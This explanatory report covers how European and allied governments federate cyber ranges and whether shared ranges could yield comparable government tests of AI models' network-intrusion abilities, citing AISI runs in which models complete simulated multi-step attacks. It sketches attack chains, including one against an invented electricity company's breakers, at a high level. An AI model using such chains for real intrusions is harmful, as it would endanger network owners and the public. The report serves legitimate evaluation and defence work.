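# Linking cyber ranges across European institutions and allied governments, and their use for common tests of AI intrusion

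## What is a cyber range, and what does it mean to federate several?

A cyber range is a closed copy of computer networks where people can attack and defend machines without affecting any real system. Armed forces train network defenders on ranges, universities teach on them, and companies try out products on them before release. More recently, government testers have used them to find out how far an AI model gets when told to break into a network. Since 2015, European institutions and allied governments have tried to connect their ranges, or at least to agree on common ways to describe and run exercises and tests on them.

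*Cyber Ranges*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a range as an interactive simulation of an organisation's network, systems, tools and applications, connected to a simulated internet. The European Cyber Security Organisation (ECSO), a Brussels body whose members include companies, research centres and public administrations, found such definitions too static. Its *Understanding Cyber Ranges* (2020) defines a range as a platform, meaning the technology for building, delivering and using such simulations, plus any extra parts a particular use requires. ECSO's *Cyber Range Features Checklist* (2025) repeats that wording. Under this definition, the simulated network is content that operators can take down, replace and perhaps move to another range. This content is usually called a scenario, which consists of the machines and networks together with any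 storyline, events and goals.

### What a range contains

A small, invented electricity company has a public web server, ten office computers running Windows, and a login server that checks everyone's passwords. A firewall separates these from a control room with one operator's workstation and one controller, which opens and closes the circuit breakers at a substation. To cut the power, an attacker might send a clerk a malicious email, take over the clerk's computer and find an administrator's password there. With that password, the attacker could take over the login server, then cross the firewall to the operator's workstation and open the breakers.

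To put this company on a range, the operator starts with physical servers, its own or a cloud provider's. Software called a hypervisor divides each server into virtual machines, which behave like separate computers, so the whole office might fit on one or two servers. A lighter method, the container, bundles an application with the files it needs and shares the underlying operating system. Containers cost less to run, but ECSO points out that they cannot by themselves reproduce a full Windows office network with its central login service, so the office needs virtual machines. The breaker controller may have to be a physical device, since virtualisation cannot reproduce every piece of industrial equipment.

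Orchestration software automatically creates the machines, assigns their addresses, plants the weaknesses and wipes everything afterwards so that the next team starts with the same network. A technician could do this by hand for fourteen machines, but ECSO treats orchestration as a practical necessity once a scenario runs to hundreds or thousands. It also helps testers, who nearly always need to repeat an attack many times from an identical start, something trainers seldom need.

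A simulated company is unrealistic without staff, and a malicious email has no effect if no one opens it. Many ranges therefore run scripts that act as employees, browsing the web, sending mail and using the company's business systems. Ranges may also imitate the outside services the company depends on, such as name lookup, software updates and news sites, though operators often leave these out because convincing copies take so much work. The attacks come from a human "red team" or from software. When ECSO surveyed the field in 2020, the attack software in many ranges did little more than replay recorded network traffic.

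Scoring varies just as much. A basic system collects participants' answers to questions such as which account the intruder used. A more elaborate one checks automatically whether the web server still responds and whether anyone has altered its files, and draws on records of traffic, memory contents and typed commands. In the electricity company example, a trainer might score the defenders on minutes of power lost and the attackers on how many steps in the attack chain they completed. Someone has to choose between these measures before the exercise starts.

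Few ranges have all of these parts. ECSO concedes that a powerful laptop with a virtual network on it could count as an extreme case of a cyber range. Both NIST and ECSO have tried to make the term more precise by classifying ranges. Ranges are used to test systems before deployment and for research, teaching, hiring, national competitions and military exercises. In a capture-the-flag contest, players find weaknesses in target systems, often while protecting their own. In a live-fire exercise, a red team attacks continuously while a blue team tries to keep the network running. The best-known European live-fire exercise is Locked Shields, which NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia holds every year.

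### Federation and integration

ECSO took the word federation from information technology, where it means a group of providers who agree on common standards of operation. For cyber ranges, ECSO names three things the group might agree on: a language for describing scenarios, a way of stating what each range can do, and a procedure for requesting and supplying services. Integration, by contrast, means that two or more ranges communicate to deliver a single simulated environment spread across them. Federated ranges may be integrated, but ECSO says explicitly that they don't need to be.

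Suppose two countries each own a range, and both want to use the electricity company. In a federation, the operators agree on a format for a file that lists the fourteen machines, the weaknesses planted in them, the poisoned email and the goal of opening the breakers. Each operator loads the file and builds the entire company on its own servers with its own software, without connecting the two sites. Teams in both countries then face the same company, as nearly as the file can make it. A federation can also be as limited as a shared catalogue, showing that only the second country has real breaker controllers, and an agreed form for booking time on them.

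In an integration, two ranges simulate a single electricity company. The first hosts the web server and the office, the second hosts the control room, and an encrypted tunnel across the internet carries traffic between them. An attacker can take over the clerk's computer in one country and go on to reach the breakers in the other, an attack that neither range could stage in full alone.

Before connecting their ranges through the tunnel, the operators must plan address blocks that do not overlap. Otherwise, if both use addresses beginning with 192.168.1, a message for 192.168.1.20 has two possible destinations. The connection also needs enough bandwidth. The two orchestration systems, which may be built on different technologies, have to coordinate when their machines start and stop, and the scenario's author has to know where each machine is hosted.

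For these reasons ECSO rates integration as the harder of the two, technically and logistically. That is probably right for ranges of different makes, but it is less clear for ranges of the same make. Two willing operators of such ranges can agree on addresses between themselves, while a file format that many different ranges all interpret the same way takes a lot of negotiation and may still leave gaps.

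Few projects keep to ECSO's vocabulary. *ACTING* (Christou, Michalopoulou and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a training platform supported by the European Defence Fund, describes federated ranges as ranges interconnected under common operational and technical agreements, which covers both the agreement and the connection. In *Presentation of the Slovenian-Croatian Federation of Cyber Training Facilities* (2025), Slovenia's government used "federation" for two ranges joined so closely that users experienced them as one, which ECSO would call an integration. Readers of project announcements therefore have to check whether traffic ever passed between the ranges. From here on, "federation" means the agreement and "integration" means the live connection, regardless of the terms a project used.

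### Why governments want to link ranges

Christou and colleagues distinguish a range's capability (the kinds of things it can simulate) from its capacity (how much it can simulate). Much of the case for federating ranges depends on this distinction.

A range first reaches the limits of its capability when an exercise crosses into another sector. One that reproduces a bank well may be unable to simulate railways or satellites, yet real incidents spread from one sector to the next. Oikonomou, Mengidis and colleagues (2021), in *ECHO Federated Cyber Range*, argue that no single organisation could afford to own and run every necessary kind of range, and that few could assemble the expertise. The European Defence Agency (EDA), which ran a project to link national ranges, reached a similar view. Its project officer, Mario Beccia, said that very few national ranges could realistically simulate all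 the threats, the assets under attack and the defences. He proposed giving each partner "a slice of the scenario" and joining the slices at a set time. This is integration, and the electricity company with its office in one country and its control room in another is a small example of it.

Capacity is the simpler problem. According to Oikonomou and colleagues, large defence exercises have shown that one provider cannot realistically supply an environment of hundreds or thousands of virtual machines. GOV.SI reported in July 2025 that Slovenia's and Croatia's ranges were each sufficient for ordinary national use but too small for complex international exercises, and that an upgrade would have been extremely expensive. The two ministries linked their ranges, which came from the same manufacturer, for a two-day exercise. One blue team, with members from both nations and working in both countries,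 defended the network of a fictional energy hub. The Slovenian ministry said the link overcame the limits of national capacity without further investment, though its announcement does not give the cost of either the link or an upgrade.

Renting machines from a commercial cloud is one alternative, but ECSO gives two reasons for caution. Cloud companies restrict disruptive attacks, such as floods of traffic, that might harm their own infrastructure, and the customer loses some control over its data. Losing control of data especially concerns governments, because records from a range can reveal how good a country's defenders are. This concern remains when a government borrows an ally's machines instead.

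Official documents also describe ranges as scarce. The EU's framework for joint defence projects, Permanent Structured Cooperation (PESCO), has included an Estonian-led range project since 2021, and PESCO's *Cyber Ranges Federation (CRF)* (2025) calls ranges "essential, scarce, and with different capabilities". Pooling is meant to make existing ranges more available. Cybil Portal's *Cyber Ranges Federation Project*, an entry in a directory of cyber cooperation projects, describes an effort to connect national cyber defence communities, expressly including countries without a range, instead of building a new European range.

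Exercises also involve several countries because the systems under attack span borders. Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises* reports that more than 5,000 people took part in a two-day exercise in June 2026, in which simulated attacks compromised port logistics and stopped cross-border trains. This is limited support for linking ranges, because ministries can rehearse who calls whom without a shared network, and a tabletop discussion may serve them better. A link is worthwhile when technicians in different countries have to work on the same failing machines.

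### AI intrusion assessments

In an AI intrusion assessment, the attacker on the range is an AI agent, a model joined to software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. This software, called the scaffold, passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the results and keeps notes. One complete attempt is called a run. A token is a word or part of a word, and the token budget limits how many the model may read and write during a run, which also limits the computing effort. Testers divide the attack into steps and count how many the agent completes. For the electricity company, the five steps might be the clerk's computer, the administrator's password, the login server, the operator's workstation and the breakers. An agent that finds the password and then runs out of tokens has completed two steps.

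Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a real assessment in these terms in April 2026, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Its range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten runs, each with a budget of 100 million tokens, and averaged 22 steps. The network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result is weak evidence about attacks on well-defended companies. By 1 December 2026, two OpenAI models had beaten AISI's hardest range in every completed run, according to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. That range has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI tested both models with their cyber safeguards switched off.

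Such scores depend heavily on the test conditions. On The Last Ones, models kept completing more steps as their token budgets grew. For a separate set of shorter tasks, AISI limits every model to 2.5 million tokens and a simple scaffold so that it can compare them, though it acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that this understates what they can do. Two governments that test the same model with different token budgets, scaffolds or networks can therefore publish different scores that are both correct.

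That is awkward for governments, since the same models are sold in all their countries and each government has to decide how worried to be. Some already work together. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presents a joint study of one model by Britain and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a wider group of government testers, includes nine countries and the European Union. It ran a joint exercise on testing agents, including their cybersecurity, which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes in *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). But the Network's guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), does not cover agent tests and refers readers elsewhere for scaffolds and test environments,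 which an intrusion assessment has to specify.

Military exercises mostly link ranges to make one scenario larger. A common assessment would instead run the same scenario several times at several sites, with results consistent enough that a difference between two scores reflects the models and not the sites. Results have to agree when one site repeats the test under the same conditions (repeatability) and when different sites carry out the same test (reproducibility). The question is whether the ranges that European and allied governments have linked, or the standards they have agreed, could give them AI intrusion results that are both repeatable and reproducible.

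## Do the NIST and ECSO classifications make ranges comparable?

To compare an AI agent's scores from two ranges, governments need to know how similar the ranges are. NIST and ECSO have each published a scheme for describing ranges, and academics have proposed several more. Nearly all of these schemes help people choose a range for teaching or write a purchase order, which is easier than showing that two ranges would give an attacker the same test.

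### The NIST guide

NIST's main publication on the subject is *The Cyber Range: A Guide* (2023). Members of the community around NICE, NIST's cybersecurity education programme, wrote it for people choosing ranges for courses, certification and workplace training.

The guide splits a range into five technical components. The underlying infrastructure consists of physical servers, storage and network equipment. A virtualisation layer shares out this hardware and separates it from the exercise. The target infrastructure is the network that students attack or defend, such as the electricity company's. An orchestration layer builds the target and connects the other components, while a learning management system delivers lessons and tracks students' progress. Tests of AI intrusion could omit the lessons but would need everything else.

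The guide also sorts ranges into four types, according to what the target network runs on. *Classifying Cyber Ranges* (2025), a reference article from the University of West Florida, adopts these types and defines each one. For the electricity company they would work out like this:

- In a simulation range, all fourteen machines are virtual, and software imitates the breaker controller.
- In an overlay range, the company runs on top of a network that already has another job. A university might let the exercise share the servers and switches that carry its ordinary traffic.
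- In an emulation range, the operator sets aside physical equipment for the exercise and wires it up to match the company's network.
- A hybrid range mixes these approaches. The office could be virtual and the breaker controller real.

NIST added a checklist of features for buyers, but stated that the guide proposes no scoring or ranking of ranges. A buyer can learn from the guide that two ranges are both simulations, but not whether they are equivalent or whether one is better.

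### The ECSO scheme

ECSO published its own scheme in 2020, after criticising an earlier one-page NIST definition for covering only the simulated environment. It compared that definition to a dictionary entry describing a car as a vehicle with an engine, four wheels and some seats. Such an entry is enough for cars because people have long experience of them and can tell a racing car from a family one. Buyers of ranges had only a few years' experience, and a range is far easier to repurpose than a car. ECSO therefore described ranges by what people could do with them.

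ECSO lists nine functionalities: orchestration, simulation of internet services, simulation of attacks, simulation of user activity, tools for writing scenarios, management of trainees' competences, data collection and analysis, scoring and reporting, and tools for instructors. A range does not need any of them to qualify as a cyber range. ECSO's table shows which functionalities are desirable for each of ten use cases, including security testing, recruitment and national competitions.

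ECSO's table fits AI intrusion assessments badly. Under security testing, the closest use case by name, it marks only attack simulation. Someone testing an AI agent also needs orchestration to reset the network between runs, data collection to record what the agent did, and scoring to count its steps. Competence assessment is a better match because the table marks orchestration and scoring for it, although ECSO, reasonably for 2020, had human candidates in mind.

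ECSO's *Cyber Range Features Checklist & List of European Providers* (2022) turned these ideas into a form for buyers. The form began with Cyber Skills, an Irish education project that wanted to buy a training range, and ECSO's members then revised it. Further editions followed in 2024 and 2025. ECSO says in the 2025 edition that the form extends NIST's checklist, but it still cites NIST's 2020 draft instead of the finished guide.

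The form records where the range is, which virtualisation software it uses, how many users it supports and whether it is available more than 95 or 99 per cent of the time. It also covers industrial protocols, team roles, and whether users can export a scenario or import one from "a compatible source". A single box, under scalability, covers whether the range can federate.

ECSO advises buyers to have providers fill in the checklist, with evidence where necessary, so a completed checklist is mostly a seller's account of its own product. This is adequate for a first round of purchasing, and ECSO also plans a brokerage service to match users with ranges. But a seller's account is weak evidence that two ranges behave alike.

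The provider list is weaker still. It lists 20 entries as commercial and five as open source, and many of the descriptions read like advertising. One company promises a "hyperrealistic" training environment. The entry for PrepJam describes storytelling, group discussion and decision-making but doesn't mention a simulated computer network, so it does not appear to meet ECSO's own definition of a range.

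### Disagreements over words

NIST's and ECSO's definitions of a range are now closer than ECSO's criticism suggests. According to *Classifying Cyber Ranges*, NIST's 2023 guide calls a range an interactive platform and includes the orchestration ECSO wanted among its five components. The two bodies still differ in emphasis, as NIST sorts ranges by the equipment the target network runs on, while ECSO looks mainly at what users can do with the range.

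The vocabulary causes more trouble, because NIST and ECSO use "simulation" differently. In NIST's classification, a simulation is one of four types of range and is built from virtual machines. ECSO's term "simulation environment" covers everything a range reproduces, including physical parts. ECSO also wants people to distinguish simulating an attack from emulating one, but doesn't explain the distinction. Its checklist puts realistic traffic, imitation staff and automated defence under "realism of the emulation".

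Ear, Remy and Xu (2023), in *Towards Automated Cyber Range Design*, define "simulation" and "emulation" in yet another way. A simulation reproduces only selected properties of a system, while an emulation reproduces a fuller set. They count virtual machines as very high-fidelity emulation. They also studied 45 range designs and drew up 22 attributes for matching a design to a customer's needs.

A virtual Windows computer is therefore a simulation under the NIST guide's definition but an emulation under that of Ear and colleagues, whose fidelity scale runs from low for simulation to high for emulation. Anyone who applied the NIST term to that scale would give an entirely virtual range the lowest mark, although Ear and colleagues' reasoning would give it the highest.

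Confusion over how to classify ranges is long-standing. A 2013 review sorted 30 ranges into simulations and emulations, according to *A Survey of Cyber Range Training Exercise Scenario Description Generation and Execution*. In 2021, *The Current State of The Art and Future of European Cyber Range Ecosystem*, which drew on work by ECSO and four EU pilot projects, still found that the various forms of range needed clarification.

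### What the academic reviews add

In *A Systematic Review of Cyber Range Taxonomies*, Lillemets and colleagues (2025) at the Technical University of Denmark tried to merge the competing schemes. They drafted a taxonomy from 18 earlier taxonomies and literature reviews, revised it against 206 further studies, and then checked the revision against the same studies. The final taxonomy has seven dimensions: scenario, environment, teaming, learning, monitoring, management and technology. Technology, their main addition, separates what a range can do, such as score a team, from the software and hardware that do it.

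Lillemets and colleagues wanted every range to fit exactly one characteristic in each dimension, but the environment types in their finished scheme overlap. If the electricity company had a virtual office in one country and a real breaker controller in another, it would fit three of them: hybrid, cyber-physical and federation. The team acknowledges that the scheme leaves out governance, regulation and organisational culture, that the literature contains little consistent information on costs, and that the scheme has yet to be validated through practical case studies.

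*Classifying Cyber Ranges*, a smaller study by the West Florida team, combines six existing frameworks and applies the result to ten ranges, using published documents. It classes seven of the ten as hybrid, so the label does little to tell them apart. The reasons for the label also vary. The Virginia Cyber Range counts as hybrid because it blends virtual environments with overlays linked to courses. CyTrONE, a training system the article describes as simulation-based, counts as hybrid because it adapts its content to the learner. The team's own range appears as a simulation in one passage and a hybrid in another.

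The team also ran a live trial on that range. They broke into an old Windows server from a different part of the network, then probed a machine from within its own part, and confirmed that their monitoring tools recorded both. The trial was a fair test of the monitoring but gives much weaker support for the classification. Testing the classification would require at least two people to classify the same range separately and see whether they agreed.

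The article is more useful on what the field lacks. It finds no shared definition of fidelity, meaning how closely a range reproduces real systems and threats, and no systematic way to measure it. It also finds no common standards for telemetry, the records of activity on a range, and no public collections of verified scenarios for institutions to share. Range operators rarely publish measurements of network delay or of what happens when many users compete for the same hardware. Any one of these gaps would make it harder to compare AI results.

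None of the academic schemes handles federation well. Lillemets and colleagues list it twice, as a type of environment and as a technology, and mostly use the term to mean linking separate sites, which is closer to integration. They warn that operators of linked sites struggle to make their orchestration systems work together, manage delays and trust each other's records. Ear and colleagues give federation only two options, "stand alone" and "integrated". *Classifying Cyber Ranges* discusses federation as a way to increase scale but has no category for it. Two institutes that share a scenario format but have no network connection would therefore be hard to classify, although a common AI test may need nothing more.

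### One test network under six descriptions

Suppose a government institute builds a corporate network of 32 machines for testing AI agents. The network has 20 office computers, six internal servers, three developers' machines, two public web servers and one administrator's workstation. They are spread over four subnets, which are sections of a network with controls on the traffic between them. The machines are virtual and run on the institute's own hardware, and scripts imitate the staff. The agent starts with an ordinary employee's account on one office computer and has to reach a database of customer records.

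The various schemes would describe this network roughly as follows.

| Scheme | Description of the 32-machine network |
|---|---|
| NIST guide | Simulation range, on site, for testing |
| ECSO, functionalities | Has orchestration, user activity simulation, data collection and scoring; lacks instructor tools and competency management |
| ECSO, 2025 checklist | On premise; named virtualisation software; human behaviour simulation; red-team role; internet connection configurable for each scenario |
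| Lillemets and colleagues | Static scenario for security testing; AI-based agent on the red team; network and application monitoring; virtual machines on premise |
| *Classifying Cyber Ranges* | Government users; testing; simulation; on-site deployment; offensive operations |
| Ear and colleagues | Stand-alone; office IT; high fidelity; fewer than 100 users |

Suppose an allied institute builds its own 32-machine network with the same layout. Every row of the table could be the same for both networks, yet an agent might take over one within an hour and make no progress on the other.

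### What an AI test also has to fix

Software versions alone could produce that difference. In the West Florida trial, the attackers used EternalBlue, an exploit for an old Windows file-sharing protocol. It worked because the target ran Windows Server 2008, which still had the protocol switched on; newer versions disable it automatically. Two institutes could both record "Windows server" even though this attack would succeed at only one of them.

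Lillemets and colleagues removed operating systems from their taxonomy because every machine has one and specific systems soon go out of date. This is sensible for a taxonomy meant to last, but an intrusion test requires knowing the version, updates and settings of every machine on the day of the run.

In ECSO's checklist, a tick for a blue team or for automated defence means only that the range can support it. A test report also has to state who or what was defending during the run, which alarms they could see and what they could do in response. The test is much harder if the defender locks a stolen account after five minutes than if it only logs the theft.

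None of the schemes has a field for the agent's starting access. AISI's conclusion about Claude Mythos Preview applied to systems "where access to a network has been gained", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that British and American evaluators also gave Kimi K3 initial access to The Last Ones, and that it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. If it had started outside the network, it would have had to find a way in first, and the same model might have scored lower.

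Testers also have to agree on what counts as completing a step. Suppose one step in the 32-machine network is to obtain the administrator's password. One institute might count the step as complete as soon as the password appears in the agent's output, while the other waits until the agent logs in with it. An agent that finds the password but never uses it would then get different scores from the two institutes. ECSO's scheme records whether a range has a scoring system, but not its scoring rules.

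Internet access is a partial exception, because ECSO's checklist covers whether machines on the range can go online to download and install software. The possible answers are yes, no and configurable for each scenario. "Configurable" is probably the best answer for a buyer, but another tester can't tell from it whether a particular run had a connection. A connected agent could download attack tools or look up a published solution, instead of relying only on the model's training and what the testers left on its machine.

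Ear and colleagues warn that the sensors operators use to manage a range can spoil an experiment by leaving traces that don't belong in it. An agent might find monitoring software at one institute, mistake it for part of the company's network and use much of its token budget investigating it.

The token budget also has to match, but it is a property of the run rather than the range, so a classification of ranges can't be expected to cover it.

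A classification is most useful when institutes are first looking for somewhere to run a test. They can use it to rule out a range that has only containers and so cannot reproduce a full Windows office, or to find one with the right industrial controllers. They cannot use it to establish that two ranges are equivalent, because ranges with the same labels can host very different networks, and the same network can be labelled differently from one range to another. To show equivalence, they would need a full specification of the network and the run, preferably machine-readable, and then evidence that the same agent scores similarly at both sites.

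## What have European and allied governments built together?

A full specification helps several governments only if they agree to use it, and European defence ministries have spent more than a decade trying to agree about ranges. The EDA proposed cooperation on cyber defence testing, training and exercises in 2012, and announced in July 2015 that its military requirements for ranges had been officially endorsed. According to Shephard's defence news report *EDA cyber ranges project gets approval* (2015), a working group was to settle the arrangements by late 2015 and start work in early 2016, with full operation planned for 2018.

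### The EDA project

The project launched late, on 12 May 2017. Shephard's *EDA launches cyber project* names eleven contributing states: Austria, Belgium, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Greece, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands, Portugal and Sweden. They planned to take 36 months and split the work into 30 packages over two rounds of development, which the agency called spirals. The Netherlands would lead the first 19 packages for about 18 months, and Finland would lead the other 11 after a review. Greece co-led the project with them. The states wanted to make existing ranges more available and use them more, and the agency promised a website for coordinating courses and exercises by the end of 2017.

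By September 2018 the participating states had finished the first spiral, which produced documents but no working link. EDA's *Cyber Ranges Federation Project reaches new milestone* (2018) describes formal requirements and a draft high-level architecture for connecting the national ranges. Military and academic experts from the participating states contributed, and NATO took part as an observer. The coordination website was still being tested. Under the 2015 plan, the system should have been fully running that year, but its members were only about to start building it. Finland took over on 5 September 2018 to implement the requirements and bring exercise specialists together to pool their resources.

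Fourteen months later, in November 2019, the project held a live multinational demonstration exercise in Helsinki, according to a July 2021 EDA factsheet catalogued by Cybil Portal. The exercise was timed to coincide with a meeting of the agency's cyber defence team and was meant to show the practical benefits of connecting member states' ranges and using them jointly. That wording suggests the ranges were integrated, but the factsheet doesn't name them, describe the scenario or give any measurements, and the teams may simply have logged in to each other's ranges. The factsheet is reasonable evidence that the states could connect ranges for an event, but it doesn't show whether they kept them connected afterwards.

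The factsheet treats everything from 2017 to 2019 as a first phase, so the Finnish-led spiral of 2018 belongs to that phase. A second phase began in 2020 with three sub-projects:

- a business case for using AI in cyber defence exercises, which the states hoped would lead to a follow-on project implementing one of its scenarios;
- a formal language for defining exercises, with automation to make a scenario easier to deploy;
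- a federated service for situational awareness and scoring, meaning a common picture of what is happening during an exercise and a partly automatic way of assessing the participants.

The language and the scoring service come close to what a common AI intrusion assessment would need. The AI sub-project is less relevant than it sounds, because it looked at using AI to help run exercises rather than at measuring AI models. All three were still under way in July 2021, and the factsheet reports no finished language or scoring service.

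### Why eleven states became eight

The same factsheet lists only eight participating states: Austria, Belgium, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Italy, Latvia and Sweden. All but Italy were among the original eleven. The other four original participants, Greece, Ireland, the Netherlands and Portugal, are not listed, even though the Netherlands had led the first spiral and Greece had been a co-lead.

EDA does not explain the change from eleven states to eight. Most likely, the eleven had joined the development work, and the eight had also signed a memorandum of understanding for sharing. Six states signed one in 2018, confirming that they intended to contribute their own ranges, and EDA expected more to sign before the end of that year. According to the factsheet, members use the project's training features under such a memorandum. EDA (2019) still described an 11-nation project. Some states may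 instead have lost interest, or both explanations may hold.

Helping to write requirements requires little commitment from a ministry. Offering an allied government time on a national range, with the records this creates, is a larger commitment, and fewer ministries had made it. This difference matters when counting support for a common AI test.

### The successor under PESCO

In November 2021 the work also became part of Cyber Ranges Federations, a PESCO project led by Estonia. The other members are Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Finland, France, Italy and Luxembourg, and the observers are Czechia, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Latvia, Poland, Romania and Sweden. According to its leaflets, the project has no EDA support.

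The states aimed to join existing national ranges into a larger cluster with more capacity and some services that no single range offered. They also aimed to share research and development so that ranges would become more standardised and staff would have less manual work. The leaflets mention research and the development of new technology, including AI, as possible uses of the cluster. They give 2023 as the year of execution and 2026 as the year of completion.

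Switzerland joined later. The EU Council approved its participation on 20 May 2025, according to *Increasing cyber defence* (2025), a press release issued that day by armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement office. The Swiss described the goal as linking national training infrastructures. The October 2025 leaflet still listed only the eight EU members.

PESCO's first success criterion, that most states in the EDA project should join as members or observers, is unusually easy to check. All eight joined. Austria, Belgium, Estonia, Finland and Italy are members, and Germany, Latvia and Sweden are observers. Greece also came back as an observer. The other criteria, which are hard to check, are a permanent federation that the relevant people can access and do use, joint funding to improve ranges (for instance through the European Defence Fund, or EDF), and cooperation with other PESCO cyber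 projects.

Progress on the permanent federation is hard to find. The leaflet of November 2024, PESCO's *Cyber Ranges Federations (CRF)*, has one line under deliverables: "No deliverables achieved yet." That was three years after the project began and a year after its planned execution. Eleven months later PESCO listed four:

- an international community to explore cooperation on ranges;
- knowledge sharing;
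- interaction with related projects and consortia;
- support for international bids to the EDF.

These have some value, since people who have never worked together are unlikely to connect military networks. But none of them is a connection between ranges, a scenario format or a service that a member could use. The community isn't new either. EDA had already reported creating one, along with a legal and operational governance model, in the phase that ended in 2019. Someone who read only the two leaflets might conclude that the project sped up in 2025, but the change may be largely in what the project counted as a deliverable.

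The planned completion year is now almost over. In June 2026, PESCO's *Cyber Ranges Federations (CRF)* web page still listed the project without the "closed" label that several other projects carry, and it reported no completed federation. *Integration of the European Capability Process in Member States' Administration* (Lawrence, 2026) lists Estonia's PESCO projects and also marks others as closed, but not this one. The project may still be doing useful work, but on the public record it had not met its central criterion by the middle of its last planned year.

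Lawrence, an analyst at an Estonian defence institute, interviewed Estonian officials who said that a PESCO project's success depends heavily on the quality of its leadership. They also saw a particular advantage in linking PESCO projects to the EDF, which funds joint defence research and development. The EDF can pay companies and institutes to build what governments agree on through PESCO. A bid connected to PESCO can also receive extra funding, although the EU doesn't publish which projects get this bonus. Given these advantages, and because the next large European range project has an Estonian leader too, the support for funding bids may be the most valuable item on the 2025 list.

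### CITADEL Range

That project, CITADEL Range, began as a draft that governments sent to the European Commission. The draft, *Next-Generation Cooperative Cyber Range Capability (NGENCR)*, claimed the support of twelve states and asked for 48 million euros. It argued that cyber range developers had produced little that was new over the previous decade and had mostly adopted techniques already common elsewhere in IT, including methods for interconnecting ranges.

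The European Commission (2024) softened the criticism and turned the draft into a call for bids. Bidders had to design, build and test prototypes for these tasks:

- exercises across borders that use classified information, for which the Commission said no EU-wide solution existed;
- exercises that cover a whole cyber operation, from planning through to review;
- AI tools for every group in an exercise, including attackers, defenders and the staff who run it;
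- digital twins, which are detailed virtual copies of real equipment, at a reasonable cost;
- a scheme for accrediting training centres and people's skills;
- coordinated sharing and pooling of ranges between their providers.

The Commission left bidders some freedom over pooling. They could demonstrate it by installing the project's tools on different ranges and federating those ranges. If they did, they should also work out the business arrangements, for example with model cooperation agreements. The Commission suggested existing methods, including the High Level Architecture, a standard for connecting separate simulations.

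It was stricter about standards. Anyone proposing a standard, such as one for writing scenarios, had to explain how it would gain a wide body of users, and failing to do so could invalidate that part of the bid. The Commission reasoned that a standard's success depends as much on its community as on its content. This seems right, and it applies to AI testing because even an excellent file format for the electricity company doesn't help if only one institute can load it.

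The draft would have required the winners to get their systems certified for classified information. In the final call, bids "should" cover certification, but only qualification, meaning evidence that the design meets its requirements, is still mandatory. The winners must therefore build a prototype for classified exercises, but they could meet the mandatory terms without a national authority clearing it for use. Many governments would treat a strong AI agent's full attack records as sensitive, so the lack of certification could be a serious obstacle for them.

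A consortium led by CR14, the Estonian foundation that runs the country's national range, won the call. The project has a budget of 60.4 million euros, including 48 million from the EU, according to CybExer (2026), an Estonian range company in the consortium. CybExer counts 39 organisations from 18 EU states in the consortium, including universities and large defence firms such as Airbus, Leonardo and Thales. The project runs from 1 November 2025 to 30 April 2029, according to the Royal Military Academy, the Belgian partner.

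The CITADEL Range partners will make tools that countries can add to the cyber ranges they already have, and a country could take one tool without the rest. Despite the project's name, the partners don't plan to build a range. Jamk (2025), a Finnish university of applied sciences, expects the project to use and develop its range, among others. Finland already runs national exercises on Jamk's range.

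*CITADEL Range*, from KIOS CoE, a research centre at the University of Cyprus, describes seven solutions connected through a common protocol. A protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages, which could, for example, let one company's scoring tool read events from a range built by another. The Belgian academy also mentions a common domain-specific language, a formal language for one kind of task, as the base for all the tools. Neither partner explains how the protocol and the language fit together, or whether the language would describe a scenario down to the software version on each machine. That level of detail could determine whether the language is useful for comparing AI results.

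The plans for pooling are also still general. CybExer says the tools should let countries share scenarios and results securely across the EU. For that, the partners would have to agree on who may book another country's equipment, who pays and who may keep the records. The Commission has asked for model agreements, so it at least recognises that software won't settle these questions.

CybExer leads the project's AI work, which has six parts: a general framework, content creation, a red team, a blue team, a moderator, and analytics and reporting. The AI red team is meant for training, which requires an attacker that suits the trainees' level and teaches them something. An attacker that eases off when the defenders are struggling is of little use for intrusion assessments, which measure how far a particular model can get with a fixed token budget and scaffold. Training and testing could still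 share software for connecting an agent to a range and recording what it does, which would save some work.

Little of this exists yet. CybExer's account of July 2026, eight months into the project, describes planned work and announces no finished tool. *CITADEL Range*, the project page of the Belgian military research lab Cylab, links to a November 2025 test of how much one existing range platform, KYPO, could handle. The test is a sensible early step, but it covers a single platform and involves no link between countries. The project is due to end in 2029, so it is unsurprising that the consortium has little to show so far, but the PESCO project's slow start is a reason not to assume that it will finish everything on time.

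CR14 also takes part in FACT (Federated Advanced Cyber physical Test range), another EDF project that is closer to testing. The partners met in Oslo in January 2024 to start the project. *Official launch of the European Defence Fund project FACT* (2024), published by Kongsberg, the Norwegian defence company that coordinates it, says the 19 participants come from 15 countries and want to test how vulnerable equipment is to cyber attack. Lawrence puts the EU's contribution at 27 million euros. Buyers must be able to trust the findings of a vehicle or radio test, a standard rarely applied to training exercises. FACT's methods could therefore be more useful to AI testers than those of a larger training project, although it tests the equipment under attack, not the attacker's skill.

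### The NATO range in Estonia

Many countries already use NATO's Cyber Range, which is also Estonia's national range, CR14. The Estonian Ministry of Defence's *Cyber security* page says Estonia is home to NATO's Cyber Range, while The Record, a cybersecurity news site, calls CR14 Estonia's national range. The ministry set up CR14 as a foundation, and NATO runs exercises on it. In 2019, *Cyber Estonia*, from EUCOM, the US military command for Europe, reported that Estonia, together with NATO members and partners, had spent more than 10 million euros on developing range capabilities in Estonia. The foreign share came through memorandums of understanding.

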